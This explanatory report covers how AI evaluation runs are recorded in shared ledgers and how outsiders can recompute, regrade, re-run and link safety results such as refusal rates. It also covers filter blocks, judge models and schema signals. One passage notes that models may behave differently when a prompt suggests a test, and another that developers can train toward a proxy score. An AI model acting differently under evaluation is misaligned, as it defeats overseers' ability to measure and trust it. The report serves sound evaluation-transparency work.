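# Ledgers of AI evaluation runs and the independent verification of safety results

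## Run records, ledgers and four ways to verify a safety result

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that a tester gives a model to measure something about it. A run is one execution of one evaluation on one model under fixed settings. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carry out many runs before each release. They publish the results in a long document, usually called a "system card", where safety results mostly appear as rates, such as how often the model refused harmful requests. Governments, customers and researchers rely on these rates and mostly have to take them on trust. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house.

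Published figures can be wrong because of honest mistakes. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, nineteen days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The earlier evaluations had been misconfigured, which a reader could hardly have spotted from the scores alone. A run ledger is meant to let outsiders find such faults. It collects run records from many evaluators, models or providers in one format, and its keepers correct it by adding entries, never by erasing any. The practice is new, and NIST, the US standards agency, writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

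### From test item to total score

In an invented example of a run, a developer reports that its new model safely declined 480 of 500 harmful requests, a rate of 96%.

The 500 requests are the test items. Each has an identifier and a text, such as a request for help forging a prescription. The tester may have written them or taken them from a public benchmark, a ready-made test that anyone can use.

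A piece of software called a harness sends the items to the model and scores the answers. It fits each item into a template and may add a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Two well-known harnesses are Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, and HELM, from Stanford University. The choice of harness can change a model's score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B, an early model from Meta, scored 63.7 on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with one harness and 48.8 on the same test with another.

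For each item, the harness sends a request to an API, the interface that programs use to access a model. The company whose API returns the answers is the provider. A request names the model and may set options such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The provider decides which options are available. For example, GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

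The tester sees little of what happens next. The provider routes the request to a machine, may pass the text through safety filters, and returns an answer or an error. Identical requests can return different answers, even at temperature zero. One cause is the way providers process many customers' requests together in batches, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the AAIMES Network, a group of ten governments and public bodies that work on AI measurement.

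A scorer then turns each answer into a verdict. A few lines of code can score a multiple-choice question. Deciding whether a model "safely declined" is harder, so testers often use a judge model, a second language model that compares the answer with written criteria. The verdict depends heavily on those criteria. OpenAI uses a "safe completion rate", which measures how often the model's response and actions stay within what its safety policies allow. A reply that offers only harmless information without refusing can pass on that measure, but it would fail with a scorer that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that".

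Last, the harness combines the verdicts into a total. In the example this is a plain count, but testers can use other rules. In one set of jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI lets an automated attacker try repeatedly and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. If the invented model had a 96% chance of declining each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would pass all ten of ten attempts only about 66% of the time (0.96 multiplied by itself ten times).

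### Records, ledgers and model names

A run record stores who ran an evaluation, on what model, with what settings, and what came out. It includes an instance record for each test item, with the prompt, answer, score and any error, so the invented run would have 500 instance records. When an item involves a long conversation or an agent that uses software tools, the instance also has a transcript, the full sequence of messages and tool calls.

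Most of the evidence is in the instance records. Batzner and colleagues re-ran several HELM tests and compared their results with the official ones item by item. On one reasoning test, the official records for a model family called Pythia contained empty answers, each scored zero. The new run produced real answers, with scores that were low but above zero. The zero total alone would have looked like the result of a weak model, but the empty answers pointed to a fault in how the model was served.

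Batzner and colleagues built *Every Eval Ever* as a shared format and public collection for such records, and it is close to a run ledger in the sense used here. By May 4, 2026, it held more than 200,000 aggregate results. Instance records are optional. The maintainers do not alter accepted records, and they handle errors through explicit corrections and retractions. If two scores for one model conflict, as they do for LLaMA 65B, both stay in the collection.

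A record is of little use if readers can't tell which model it describes. A model's name may not be enough to identify it, partly because several companies may serve the same model. A host is a company that serves models developed by others, as Amazon does with Anthropic's Claude models on its Bedrock service. The AAIMES Network warns that the same underlying model can have materially different capabilities at different providers, so the record should list the provider as well as the model.

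Model names also differ in whether they always refer to the same version. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, and its provider intends its identifier to refer only to that version. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. An undated name can be either. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot. OpenAI's "chat-latest" is an alias, although OpenAI calls it a snapshot in its changelog. OpenAI updated it on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, so a score for "chat-latest" means little without a date.

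Even with a true snapshot, the software around the model can change. Anthropic promises not to change the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, under an existing identifier. It can still change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and it says these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

### Recompute, regrade, re-run, link

Suppose an outsider wants to verify the invented 96%. The check that takes the least work is to recompute it. The developer must have recorded a score for every item and the rule for turning scores into a total. The rule needs to cover awkward cases. Say that 30 of the 500 requests returned only an error message, and the harness counted each error as a refusal. The model then actually declined 450 requests and complied with 20. Leaving the errors out gives 450 of 470, or 95.7%, and counting them as failures gives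 90%. If the recomputation succeeds, the published figure follows from the recorded scores under the stated rule, though the scores themselves may still be wrong.

An outsider who doubts the scores can regrade the stored answers with a different judge model or human readers. The record must then hold the full text of the prompts and answers, because scores alone can't be regraded. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends saving the raw outputs and item identifiers before any scoring software processes them. The record should also include the original judge's version, instructions and individual verdicts, so that the outsider can see where the two gradings differ.

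Regrading matters particularly for refusals. The AAIMES Network cautions in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that a judge model counting refusals may misclassify answers systematically, which would push the total in one direction. If human readers decided that 15 of the 480 "refusals" apologized and then gave the instructions anyway, the rate would drop to 93%. If they agreed with nearly all the judge's verdicts, the figure would not depend on the peculiarities of one judge.

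Both of these checks rely on the stored answers being genuine. A developer who had made up the answers, or dropped the worst ones, could still pass. An outsider can avoid relying on the developer's file by re-running the evaluation to collect new answers, but this requires a much more detailed record. The record must include the exact items and templates, the system prompt, the model identifier and provider, all the settings, the number of attempts per item, the versions of the harness and the judge, and whether safety filters were on. The provider must also still serve the model, and the outsider must have permission to use it this way.

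A re-run could succeed with a count of 478 rather than exactly 480, because answers vary by chance. Success would show that the procedure is clear enough for someone else to follow, and that whatever the provider now serves under that name behaves much as the developer reported. A failure is harder to interpret, because the developer may have erred, the outsider may have missed a setting, or the provider may have changed something. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how the models received images and advised customers to rerun any evaluations that used image inputs. Two careful testers, one working before the fix and one after, could have obtained different results under the same model name.

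Linking a result means showing that the tested model is the one people use. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of model changes that providers do not disclose, sets two conditions that together come close to this. The safety document must name an immutable identifier that outsiders can call through the API, and anyone who receives an answer from the API must be able to trace it to the evaluation of that exact version using only public information.

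Matching weights are not enough to show that the tested model is the product in use. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic releases them with different safeguards, Fable to the general public and Mythos to vetted users. A refusal rate measured on Mythos may therefore not hold for Fable. The invented developer would have to state which snapshot it tested and with which safeguards, and the provider would have to show what it serves today. If the two match, the 96% is a claim about the product in use, though it could still be false if the judge was poor or the arithmetic was wrong.

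None of these checks is possible with a score alone. On September 1, 2026, two days before publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model "refuses 91.5% of requests" on its set of cybersecurity jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for an earlier model. The announcement did not give the number of requests, the scoring method or the model snapshot. It also lacked the item scores, answers, prompts and settings, so readers could not recompute the rate, regrade the answers, repeat the test or tie the result to a specific served model. OpenAI promised more detail in the system card, which did describe its jailbreak tests at greater length, with 95% confidence intervals. An interval helps a reader judge how precise a rate is, but it does not supply the answers behind it. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that essential details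 of what was tested, and under which conditions, are often missing or scattered across sources. Some omissions have a good reason, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers.

### Reproducible and valid results

A result is reproducible if other people can follow the same procedure and get about the same answer. It is valid if the procedure measures what it is supposed to measure. The four checks provide evidence about whether the developer tested the right model and reported the test accurately, but they don't show that the test measures safety well.

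All 500 invented requests might be blunt, in English, and full of words like "bomb" and "poison", and the model might have learned to decline anything containing such words. The result would still pass all four checks, because the arithmetic is right, human graders agree with the judge, a second run gives 479, and the snapshot is the one on sale. But a user who asks for the same things politely, or in Portuguese, may still get them. Evaluators would call this a failure of construct validity, because the test measures a reaction to certain words and the developer presents it as safety. External validity, whether a result carries over from test conditions to real use, can fail separately. The AAIMES Network points out that models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, and a faithful re-run would reproduce those cues.

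The choice of items can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI built one group of its safety tests from conversations that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A 96% on these requests would mean something different from a 96% on the blunt list, though both could be equally reproducible.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat all such scores as proxies for a property that nobody measures directly. They worry that developers can optimise the proxy. If a developer trains its model on requests much like the 500, the rate may rise to 99%, and every check could confirm that figure, even though the model's behaviour on unfamiliar requests has not changed.

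Good records help here only indirectly, by letting readers examine the test items and judge what the test is worth. To do that, readers need more than the information required to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for presenting results, rates the two kinds of information separately. One measure covers the narrow set of fields needed to re-run an evaluation. The other covers the benchmark's goals, the definition of what it measures, the scoring criteria, the intended uses and the known limitations. The hypothetical developer could fill in every field needed for a re-run without explaining what it meant by "harmful".

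## What the record of one evaluation run must contain

The Every Eval Ever schema is a list of fields for describing one run, with rules for filling them in. Batzner and colleagues included a field only if an existing framework or publication reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected others to be able to supply it. These criteria favour what evaluators already record, so the schema suits ordinary benchmark scores well, but safety testers have to add a few items of their own.

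A record must have a file for the run as a whole, and may have a second, linked file with one line for each test item.

### Source, model and time

A contributor first states whether the result comes directly from a run or from a paper or leaderboard, and which organisation supplied it. Another field records the evaluator's relationship to the model's developer: "first_party" for a developer that tests its own model, and "third_party" for an independent tester. This field covers the evaluator's ties to the model but not to the benchmark, whose author may also have a stake in the result. A commenter points out this gap in *Review summary*, a July 2026 list of 79 open comments on the schema from EvalEval, the research coalition behind the schema.

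Next come the model's identifier and the route by which the tester reached the model. The field "inference_platform" is for a remote API, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and "inference_engine" is for software that the tester ran locally, such as vLLM, with its version number. A tester who runs an open model locally can record the weights file and the engine, while one who calls an API knows the address and the model name but not everything the provider runs behind them. Batzner and colleagues record the route because both the provider and the engine version can affect a model's results. Contributors often leave the route blank, and one commenter in the July review wants to make it mandatory.

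The schema also separates the time of the run from the time the record was created, and requires only the second. A contributor who copies a score from a leaderboard knows today's date but often can't find out when the run took place. Confusing the two dates could tie a result to the wrong model. If a tester ran an evaluation on "chat-latest" the day before OpenAI's August 2026 update and entered it in a ledger two days after, a reader with only the later date would think it tested the new version. Each score can also have its own date, which helps when a new judge rescores old answers.

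### Settings and the meaning of a score

The settings include temperature, the limit on output length and any stop sequences (strings that end an answer). For agents, they also include the available tools, the sandbox the agent works in, and limits on time or messages. Contributors leave out any setting they don't know rather than assume a default. EvalEval also asks developers to disclose the number of attempts and the reasoning budget, which is how much a model may work through a problem before it answers.

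The record of a safety test also needs the full system prompt, because an instruction to refuse anything about drugs could raise the refusal rate without any change to the model. OpenEval, a public collection of more than eight million model responses, has a separate field for the system prompt, which is present but empty in its sample record. An empty field is more useful than a missing one, which could mean either that there was no system prompt or that nobody recorded it.

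The record includes each score's type, its range, and whether lower is better, so that readers can interpret it. Batzner and colleagues give the example of 0.31, which is a good score on a toxicity measure but a poor one on a coding test. Refusal rates can mislead in the same way, since a high rate is good on harmful requests and bad on harmless ones.

The record should also state the denominator of each score. Perplexity, for example, measures how poorly a model predicts a text. On one standard text, the same predictions from Meta's Llama-2-7B give a perplexity of 5.47 if the tester averages over tokens (word fragments) and 8.79 if the tester averages over words. For a refusal rate, the record should state whether the tester counted requests that got no reply.

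### The instance file

For each item, the instance file holds the prompt, answer and score, and can also hold details such as token counts and response time. The main record gives the file's location, its number of rows and a checksum, a short code that anyone can calculate from the file's contents. If the calculated code doesn't match the recorded one, the file has changed since someone wrote the record, though a person who can edit both files could also replace the checksum.

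Each item can also have its own hash, a similar code calculated from the prompt and the reference answer. Batzner and colleagues found these hashes useful when they repeated a HELM test called Entity-Matching. They followed the official recipe, but a change in row order within the data-processing software gave them different test items. None of the hashes matched, so they knew the scores were not comparable. A matching hash does not prove that scores are comparable, because it doesn't cover the system prompt or the template around the item.

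### What the harnesses log

Few people fill in such records by hand. Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for the logs of Inspect, HELM and the widely used lm-evaluation-harness. The three logs differ considerably.

| | Inspect | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | One log file per task | A folder of linked files | A results file, plus optional item files |
| Time | Start and end of the run and of each item | Time of each request | One date for the run |
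| Model | Name requested, name returned, any custom API address | Name of the deployment | Model type and a string of arguments |
| Items and answers | In the log | In the files on requests and item scores | Only if the tester turns on sample logging |
| Notable extras | Code version, judge, errors, retries, stop reasons | Token counts and response times | Separate hashes for item, prompt and target answer |

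Inspect's log is the most detailed. According to *inspect_ai.log*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for Inspect, it records the exact version of the evaluation code and whether the tester had unsaved changes to it. If so, the version number does not fully identify the code that ran. When someone corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old value, along with the editor's name and reason.

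By default, though, Inspect stores the raw API request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. A developer who wants all 500 raw responses has to turn on an option before the run.

Conversion can also introduce mistakes. If an item in an lm-evaluation-harness log has no numeric score, the converter gives it a zero and marks it incorrect. In a refusal test, a reader could mistake that zero for a harmful answer when nobody had scored the item. Evaluators should therefore keep the original log alongside the converted record.

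### What an API response adds

An API returns other information along with the model's answer. The sample response for GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's current reference includes an identifier, a creation time, the model's name, a separate field for refusals, the reason the model stopped, and token counts. A sample Claude response from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has much the same fields, with extra details if the request was refused.

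The record should contain both the model name in the request and the one in the response, which can be more precise. A request for "gpt-4o-mini", for example, may return a response labelled "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". Sometimes the two names refer to different models. Testers can set Anthropic's API to pass a request to a fallback model when a safety classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers, declines it. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* lists Claude Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Claude Fable 5. With this option on, a refusal rate for Fable 5 could include answers from Opus 4.8. The API doesn't report which policy area triggered the original block. Inspect logs both models, but a harness that saved only the requested name would leave no record of the switch.

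OpenAI's response format has included an optional "system_fingerprint", a code for the model's backend configuration. If the code changes between two runs, the tester has reason to suspect that the provider changed the backend. The tester can't tell from the code what changed, and can't conclude anything from a missing code because the field is optional.

The provider's server writes all of these fields into the response, so they are the provider's assertions. The tester cannot check the model name against the weights, or verify the fingerprint, creation time or stop reason. A tester may be able to check token counts for visible text, but not for reasoning that the provider keeps hidden. Testers know first-hand which address they called, what they sent, what came back and when. A good record keeps these observations separate from the provider's assertions.

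Inspect logs the response identifier along with the identifiers of the underlying requests, so that a tester can point the provider to a specific call. The response identifier is useful only if the provider still has its own logs and is willing to check them.

None of these fields records the version of the safety filters or the request router, so the date of the run is often the only clue that either has changed.

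### The judge and its instructions

The AAIMES Network asks evaluators to report the judge model's version, its instructions, and how far humans checked its work. OpenEval's sample record includes the checklist the judge followed, but it names the judge only as "gpt-4o", without the date that would identify the snapshot.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. An auditor model played the user and probed a target model over several turns. Judge models of different sizes then graded the same transcripts, and the researchers compared their verdicts with GPT-5's. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, gave a "low" or "pass" rating to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. Judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters missed about 10%, and GPT-5 itself missed 4% when it graded again. The test used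 only eight Norwegian scenarios, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, a gap this large means a developer could make a model look much safer by picking a weak judge.

The auditor accounted for about as much of the variation in scores as the judge did. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the scenarios, rubric, auditor, judge and sampling settings form a single measuring instrument, and that changing any of them creates a new instrument. The record of a multi-turn test must therefore also include the auditor's version and instructions.

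Judges can also fail to grade. A judge in a safety test reads harmful requests and answers, which its provider may block. Inspect counts scored and unscored items separately, so a reader can at least see how many verdicts are missing.

### Refusals, blocks, empty answers and errors

A model's refusal is only one of several reasons a request can fail to produce a harmful answer. A safety record needs a separate code for each reason.

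| Code | What happened | Usual sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
| model_refusal | The model declined in its own words | Text and a normal stop reason |
| filter_block | A filter outside the model stopped the request or answer | "content_filter" at OpenAI, "refusal" with a policy category at Anthropic |
| empty_answer | The call succeeded but returned no text, and no filter stepped in | Often a stop reason such as "max_tokens" |
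| api_error | The call failed | An error status and no stop reason |

Providers' labels don't match these codes exactly. OpenAI uses "content_filter" when its filters have removed content. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a classifier's block as a normal response, not an error, with the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 adds that the model's own refusals can have the same stop reason, and that the policy category shows which classifier blocked the request. But the category can be missing even when a classifier blocked the request, so its absence doesn't prove that the model itself refused. Inspect translates Anthropic's "refusal" into "content_filter", which is another reason to keep the original response.

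A block can also look like an empty answer. In the sample response from AWS, a filter has stopped a cybersecurity request, and the content is an empty list. A harness that saved only the text would store a blank, much like those Batzner and colleagues found in the official Pythia records. The stop reason distinguishes a block from an empty answer. Blanks can have other causes, such as a model reaching its output limit while still reasoning. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate codes for reaching the output limit and for filling the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once.

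Every Eval Ever has a single free-text "error" field for refusals, timeouts and API errors. One contributor might write "refused" where another writes "blocked" or nothing. The schema doesn't allow new top-level fields, so testers have to put more precise codes in the optional "metadata" field.

Without such codes, a blocked model would look incapable in a test of hacking ability, but the same block could count as a success in a refusal test. Inspect by default sends a refused item on to scoring, where it typically gets a zero that looks the same as a real failure at the task. Inspect can raise an error instead, but with its default settings that stops the whole evaluation at the first refusal. One of Inspect's built-in agents tries up to three more times after a refusal, so a record of only the last attempt would omit the earlier refusals.

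Suppose that 12 of the invented developer's 480 "refusals" were filter blocks. The model itself declined 468 requests and complied with 20. The product, meaning the model plus its filter, declined 480 of 500, or 96%. Leaving out the blocked requests, the model alone declined 468 of 488, or 95.9%. On the full list, the model's own rate could be anywhere from 93.6%, if it would have complied with all 12 blocked requests, to 96%, if it would have declined them all. The records can't narrow that range because they don't show what the model would have done with those requests.

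The difference is small overall but could be large within one category. Suppose 40 of the 500 requests were about hacking, and the product declined all 40, including all 12 that the filter blocked. The model itself declined only 28, so its own refusal rate on hacking could be as low as 70%. This matters to anyone who uses the model without that filter, for instance through a host with different filters.

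### A sample record

The developer's main record could look like this, with invented names and a shortened checksum:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "harmful-500/exampledev/model-a-2026-10-20/1794218400",
  "evaluation_timestamp": "2026-11-02T09:00:00Z",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1794218400",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "ExampleDev",
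    "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "inspect_ai", "version": "0.3.206"},
  "model_info": {
    "name": "Model A",
    "id": "exampledev/model-a-2026-10-20",
    "inference_platform": "exampledev"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "harmful-500",
    "source_data": {"dataset_name": "harmful-500", "source_type": "other"},
    "metric_config": {
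      "evaluation_description": "Share of all requests declined, including filter blocks",
      "lower_is_better": false,
      "score_type": "continuous",
      "min_score": 0,
      "max_score": 1,
      "llm_scoring": {
        "judges": [{"model_info": {"name": "Judge B", "id": "otherdev/judge-b-2026-08-01"}}],
        "input_prompt": "(full text of the judge's instructions)"
      }
    },
    "score_details": {
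      "score": 0.96,
      "details": {
        "model_refusal": 468,
        "filter_block": 12,
        "complied": 20,
        "empty_answer": 0,
        "api_error": 0
      }
    },
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": {"temperature": 1.0, "max_tokens": 2000},
      "additional_details": {
        "system_prompt": "none",
        "attempts_per_item": "1",
        "fallback_models": "none"
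      }
    }
  }],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": {
    "format": "jsonl",
    "file_path": "harmful-500_samples.jsonl",
    "hash_algorithm": "sha256",
    "checksum": "9f2c...",
    "total_rows": 500
  }
}
```

The long number is the time of the record's creation, in seconds since the start of 1970. It corresponds to November 9, 2026, a week after the run. The description of the metric makes clear that the 96% includes filter blocks, and the counts let a reader work out the other rates. One of the 12 blocked requests could have this line in the instance file, spread out here for readability:

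```json
{
  "schema_version": "instance_level_eval_0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "harmful-500/exampledev/model-a-2026-10-20/1794218400",
  "model_id": "exampledev/model-a-2026-10-20",
  "evaluation_name": "harmful-500",
  "sample_id": "217",
  "interaction_type": "single_turn",
  "input": {"raw": "(text of request 217)", "reference": "decline"},
  "output": {"raw": ""},
  "answer_attribution": [],
  "evaluation": {"score": 1.0, "is_correct": true},
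  "metadata": {
    "outcome": "filter_block",
    "provider_stop_reason": "refusal",
    "provider_category": "cyber",
    "provider_model": "model-a-2026-10-20",
    "provider_response_id": "msg_0217"
  }
}
```

The entries under "metadata" are additions for safety testing, and the prefix "provider_" identifies those taken on the provider's word. Without these entries, someone regrading the file would find a blank answer with full marks and no explanation.

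## Compiling records from many evaluators and providers into one ledger

The sample record describes one run by one developer. Its 96% is more informative alongside other testers' results for the same model, and the Every Eval Ever datastore is meant to allow that comparison. The datastore is hosted on Hugging Face, a website for AI models and datasets. Before a record is added, it goes through conversion, an automatic check and a maintainer's review. These steps make records uniform but don't test whether the scores are true.

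### From a harness log to an accepted record

The invented developer would start by running the converter for Inspect logs, which writes the main record and the instance file. When a log lacks a value, the converters fill it in by rule, and a reader can mistake the result for a value that was in the log. For example, if a HELM log has no request times, the converter enters the time of conversion as the time of the run.

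Scores can go wrong in the same way. According to Batzner and colleagues, the HELM converter takes each item's exact-match score and, if there is none, compares the answer with the reference text. That works for multiple-choice questions, but HELM's safety tests use a model to grade each reply, so a converted file could contain scores that did not come from the grader. Anyone adding HELM safety results to the ledger should compare the converted item scores with the originals.

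The converters also rewrite model names to fit the pattern "developer/model". A log entry for "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini", meaning OpenAI's model on Microsoft's Azure cloud, can become "openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". The new name identifies the snapshot but omits the host, which a reader has to look for in the platform field. Names from papers and leaderboards vary more. On May 4, 2026, the datastore had 610 results for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and 604 for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". The combined 1,214 results would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second most evaluated model, just ahead of GPT-4 with 1,211. The published total of 22,235 models therefore probably counts some models more than once.

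Each file gets a random identifier as its name, so a second run of the same test on the same model creates a new file instead of overwriting the first. Batzner and colleagues decided against building the identifier from the run's settings, because no fixed list of settings is sure to identify a single run.

The developer can check the files on its own computer before submitting them as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or reject. A program called EvalEvalBot checks for missing files, missing required fields, and values of the wrong type. It warns about likely duplicates but doesn't block them. It also allows gaps in the optional fields, because requiring those fields would exclude many existing results. A core maintainer then reviews the submission and merges it.

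These checks cover only a record's form, so a record with a made-up score would pass the automatic check if its fields were correctly formatted. The contributor guide has no instruction for the maintainer to repeat the run or regrade any answers.

### Corrections, retractions and disputes

Accepted records cannot be altered or deleted, according to *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* by IBM Research, one of the groups behind the project. Suppose the developer entered the snapshot date as 2026-10-02 when it had tested the 2026-10-20 snapshot. It would submit a corrected record under a new identifier, and each record would point to the other. If the developer found that its harness had counted errors as refusals, the maintainers would mark the record as retracted, give a brief reason and leave it in place. Researchers who had already used the old figure could still reproduce their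 analysis and see what was wrong with the figure.

Adding such a mark changes the old file, so readers have to trust the maintainers to alter nothing else. The procedure is also untried, since Batzner and colleagues describe it as a proposal and report that nobody had yet disputed a record.

When two methodologically valid runs disagree, the maintainers don't rule on which is right. The project's standard example is the 2023 model LLaMA 65B, which has two scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. It scored 63.7 in HELM and 48.8 in lm-evaluation-harness. Researchers at Hugging Face noticed the conflict and traced it to the harnesses after a long investigation. The datastore lists the harness with each score, so a reader can see the likely cause immediately. If someone submitted another MMLU score for the model without naming a harness, the project would accept it with a warning, and analysts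 could filter it out.

That case is easy because everyone agrees on what happened. Batzner and colleagues also work through a harder, hypothetical case. A contributor copies an agent's scores from a public leaderboard, and the agent's developers object that the leaderboard used an outdated harness. The maintainers would keep the record, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new run.

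This restraint has a clear benefit for safety results, because a developer can't get an unwelcome score removed by contesting it. But it also leaves readers to decide which scores to trust. A 96% from a lenient judge model and an 85% from a strict one would have equal standing, and many readers would not know which judge to believe.

Contributors can copy results to a model's own page on Hugging Face, with a link back to the full record, but the protection against removal doesn't apply there. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains that the model's owner can reject a proposed score or hide it on that page. The copying tool covers four benchmarks so far, all tests of knowledge or reasoning.

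### What the datastore contains

On May 4, 2026, the datastore held 229,572 results in 31 reporting formats. About 71% of them (162,616) came through alphaXiv, a website built around research papers. Hugging Face was the next largest source, with 12% (27,444). So a typical entry is a number that someone published in a paper, with the names of a model and a benchmark.

The rest of the record is often blank. The platform that served the model is unreported for 184,929 results and "unknown" for another 42,260, together about 99% of the total. Only 2,383 entries name a platform, including 411 for OpenAI and 152 for Anthropic. For the others, a reader can't tell whether the answers came from the developer's API, a host or a copy on the tester's own machine.

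Batzner and colleagues also report that an average of 27% of a format's entries include a platform and 23% include a temperature. These averages give each of the 31 formats equal weight, so a small leaderboard with careful records counts as much as all 162,616 results from alphaXiv. Across all entries, the share with a platform is about 1%, and the share with a temperature is probably well below 23% too.

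Information missing from a ledger record sometimes still exists at the source. *Evaluation Cards* reproduces a datastore record for OpenAI's GPT-4o that a contributor took from a HELM leaderboard. The record lists the platform and harness version as "unknown", although HELM's own run files name the deployment. Converting those files would give a fuller record than copying the leaderboard did.

Since most entries are reported scores and not run logs, outsiders can compare them but can't recompute or regrade them. Batzner and colleagues estimate that re-running them all would cost roughly $221,000 to $368,000 with mid-range or high-end models and a judge, or about $4,100 with a very cheap model and no judge. They assume 1,000 short items per benchmark and leave out agents, repeated runs and models that reason at length, so a real attempt would cost far more. It would also require guessing the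 settings for many entries, because nobody recorded them.

EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*, a guide to the datastore, advises readers to cite the date of the snapshot they saw, since the numbers change as the collection grows. It gives 632 benchmarks for June 2026. *Evaluation Cards*, which draws on the same datastore and cleans up its names, reported 101,955 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks on June 4, 2026.

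### Signals for missing settings

*Evaluation Cards* first splits each record into single results. The HELM record for GPT-4o becomes six results, one for each of five benchmarks and one for their mean, which the system keeps out of its overall averages. It then matches the names of models, benchmarks and metrics to a standard list. In a manual check of 200 names of each kind, the matching was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. A wrong match can make results from two different tests look like conflicting results on one test, or hide that two organisations ran the same test.

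The reproducibility signal shows whether a result comes with the settings needed to repeat it. In the June version, ordinary results needed two fields, the temperature and the limit on output length. Agent results also needed the agent's plan and its limits. Each required field counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is missing. The flag is 1 minus the product of these values, so it is 1 if any required field is missing.

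By that rule, 48,698 of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric (96.5%) had a gap. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' entries had none of the basic fields, while the outsiders' entries had 16.6% of them on average. Developers presumably know their own settings, so either they didn't publish them or contributors didn't copy them.

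A flag shows that something is missing, but even an unflagged record may not contain enough information to repeat the run. It could give the temperature and output limit but omit the system prompt, the provider and the snapshot.

The coalition has since changed the rule. EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* lists eight items:

- decoding settings such as temperature
- reasoning budget
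- output length
- harness
- harness version
- context handling
- test set
- number of attempts

Some items apply only to agents or reasoning models, and one filled field is enough to satisfy an item. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* later reported that 78% of 134,652 combinations lacked at least one applicable item. The fall from 96.5% to 78% doesn't show progress, because both the rule and the collection had changed.

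The eight items leave out the system prompt and the provider, both of which can change a refusal rate. They may also penalise testers for settings they couldn't choose. For example, GPT-6 Astra has a fixed temperature, so its testers may have nothing to enter under decoding.

### Signals for disagreement

The comparability signal covers results that more than one party has reported. It divides the gap between the highest and lowest score by the full range of the metric, and it raises a flag if the answer is above 0.05:

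(highest score − lowest score) ÷ (maximum possible − minimum possible) > 0.05

For LLaMA 65B on MMLU, this gives (63.7 − 48.8) ÷ 100, or 0.149, nearly three times the threshold. The system applies the same test to results from one party under different settings.

In June 2026, 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so there was little to compare. Several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the threshold in 94 (51.9%). The disagreement rate between parties was 21% in the later count on the project's website.

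Both figures are imperfect measures of how often careful testers disagree. The largest gap that *Evaluation Cards* describes is for Llama 3.2 on a harder version of MMLU, where Hugging Face reported 20.9% and the evaluation group Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two groups may have tested different ones. The name matching can create similar, smaller gaps. It files GPT-4o's November 2024 snapshot under "openai/gpt-4o" and keeps the date in a separate field, so testers who used different snapshots can appear to disagree about one model.

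The fixed threshold suits safety results poorly. Suppose one tester finds that a model complied with 1% of harmful requests and another finds 5%. The second tester found a failure rate five times as high, but the gap is only 0.04 and raises no flag. The rule also doesn't adjust for the number of items, so with 50 requests, a difference of three answers gives a gap of 0.06 and raises a flag, although chance alone could easily produce it.

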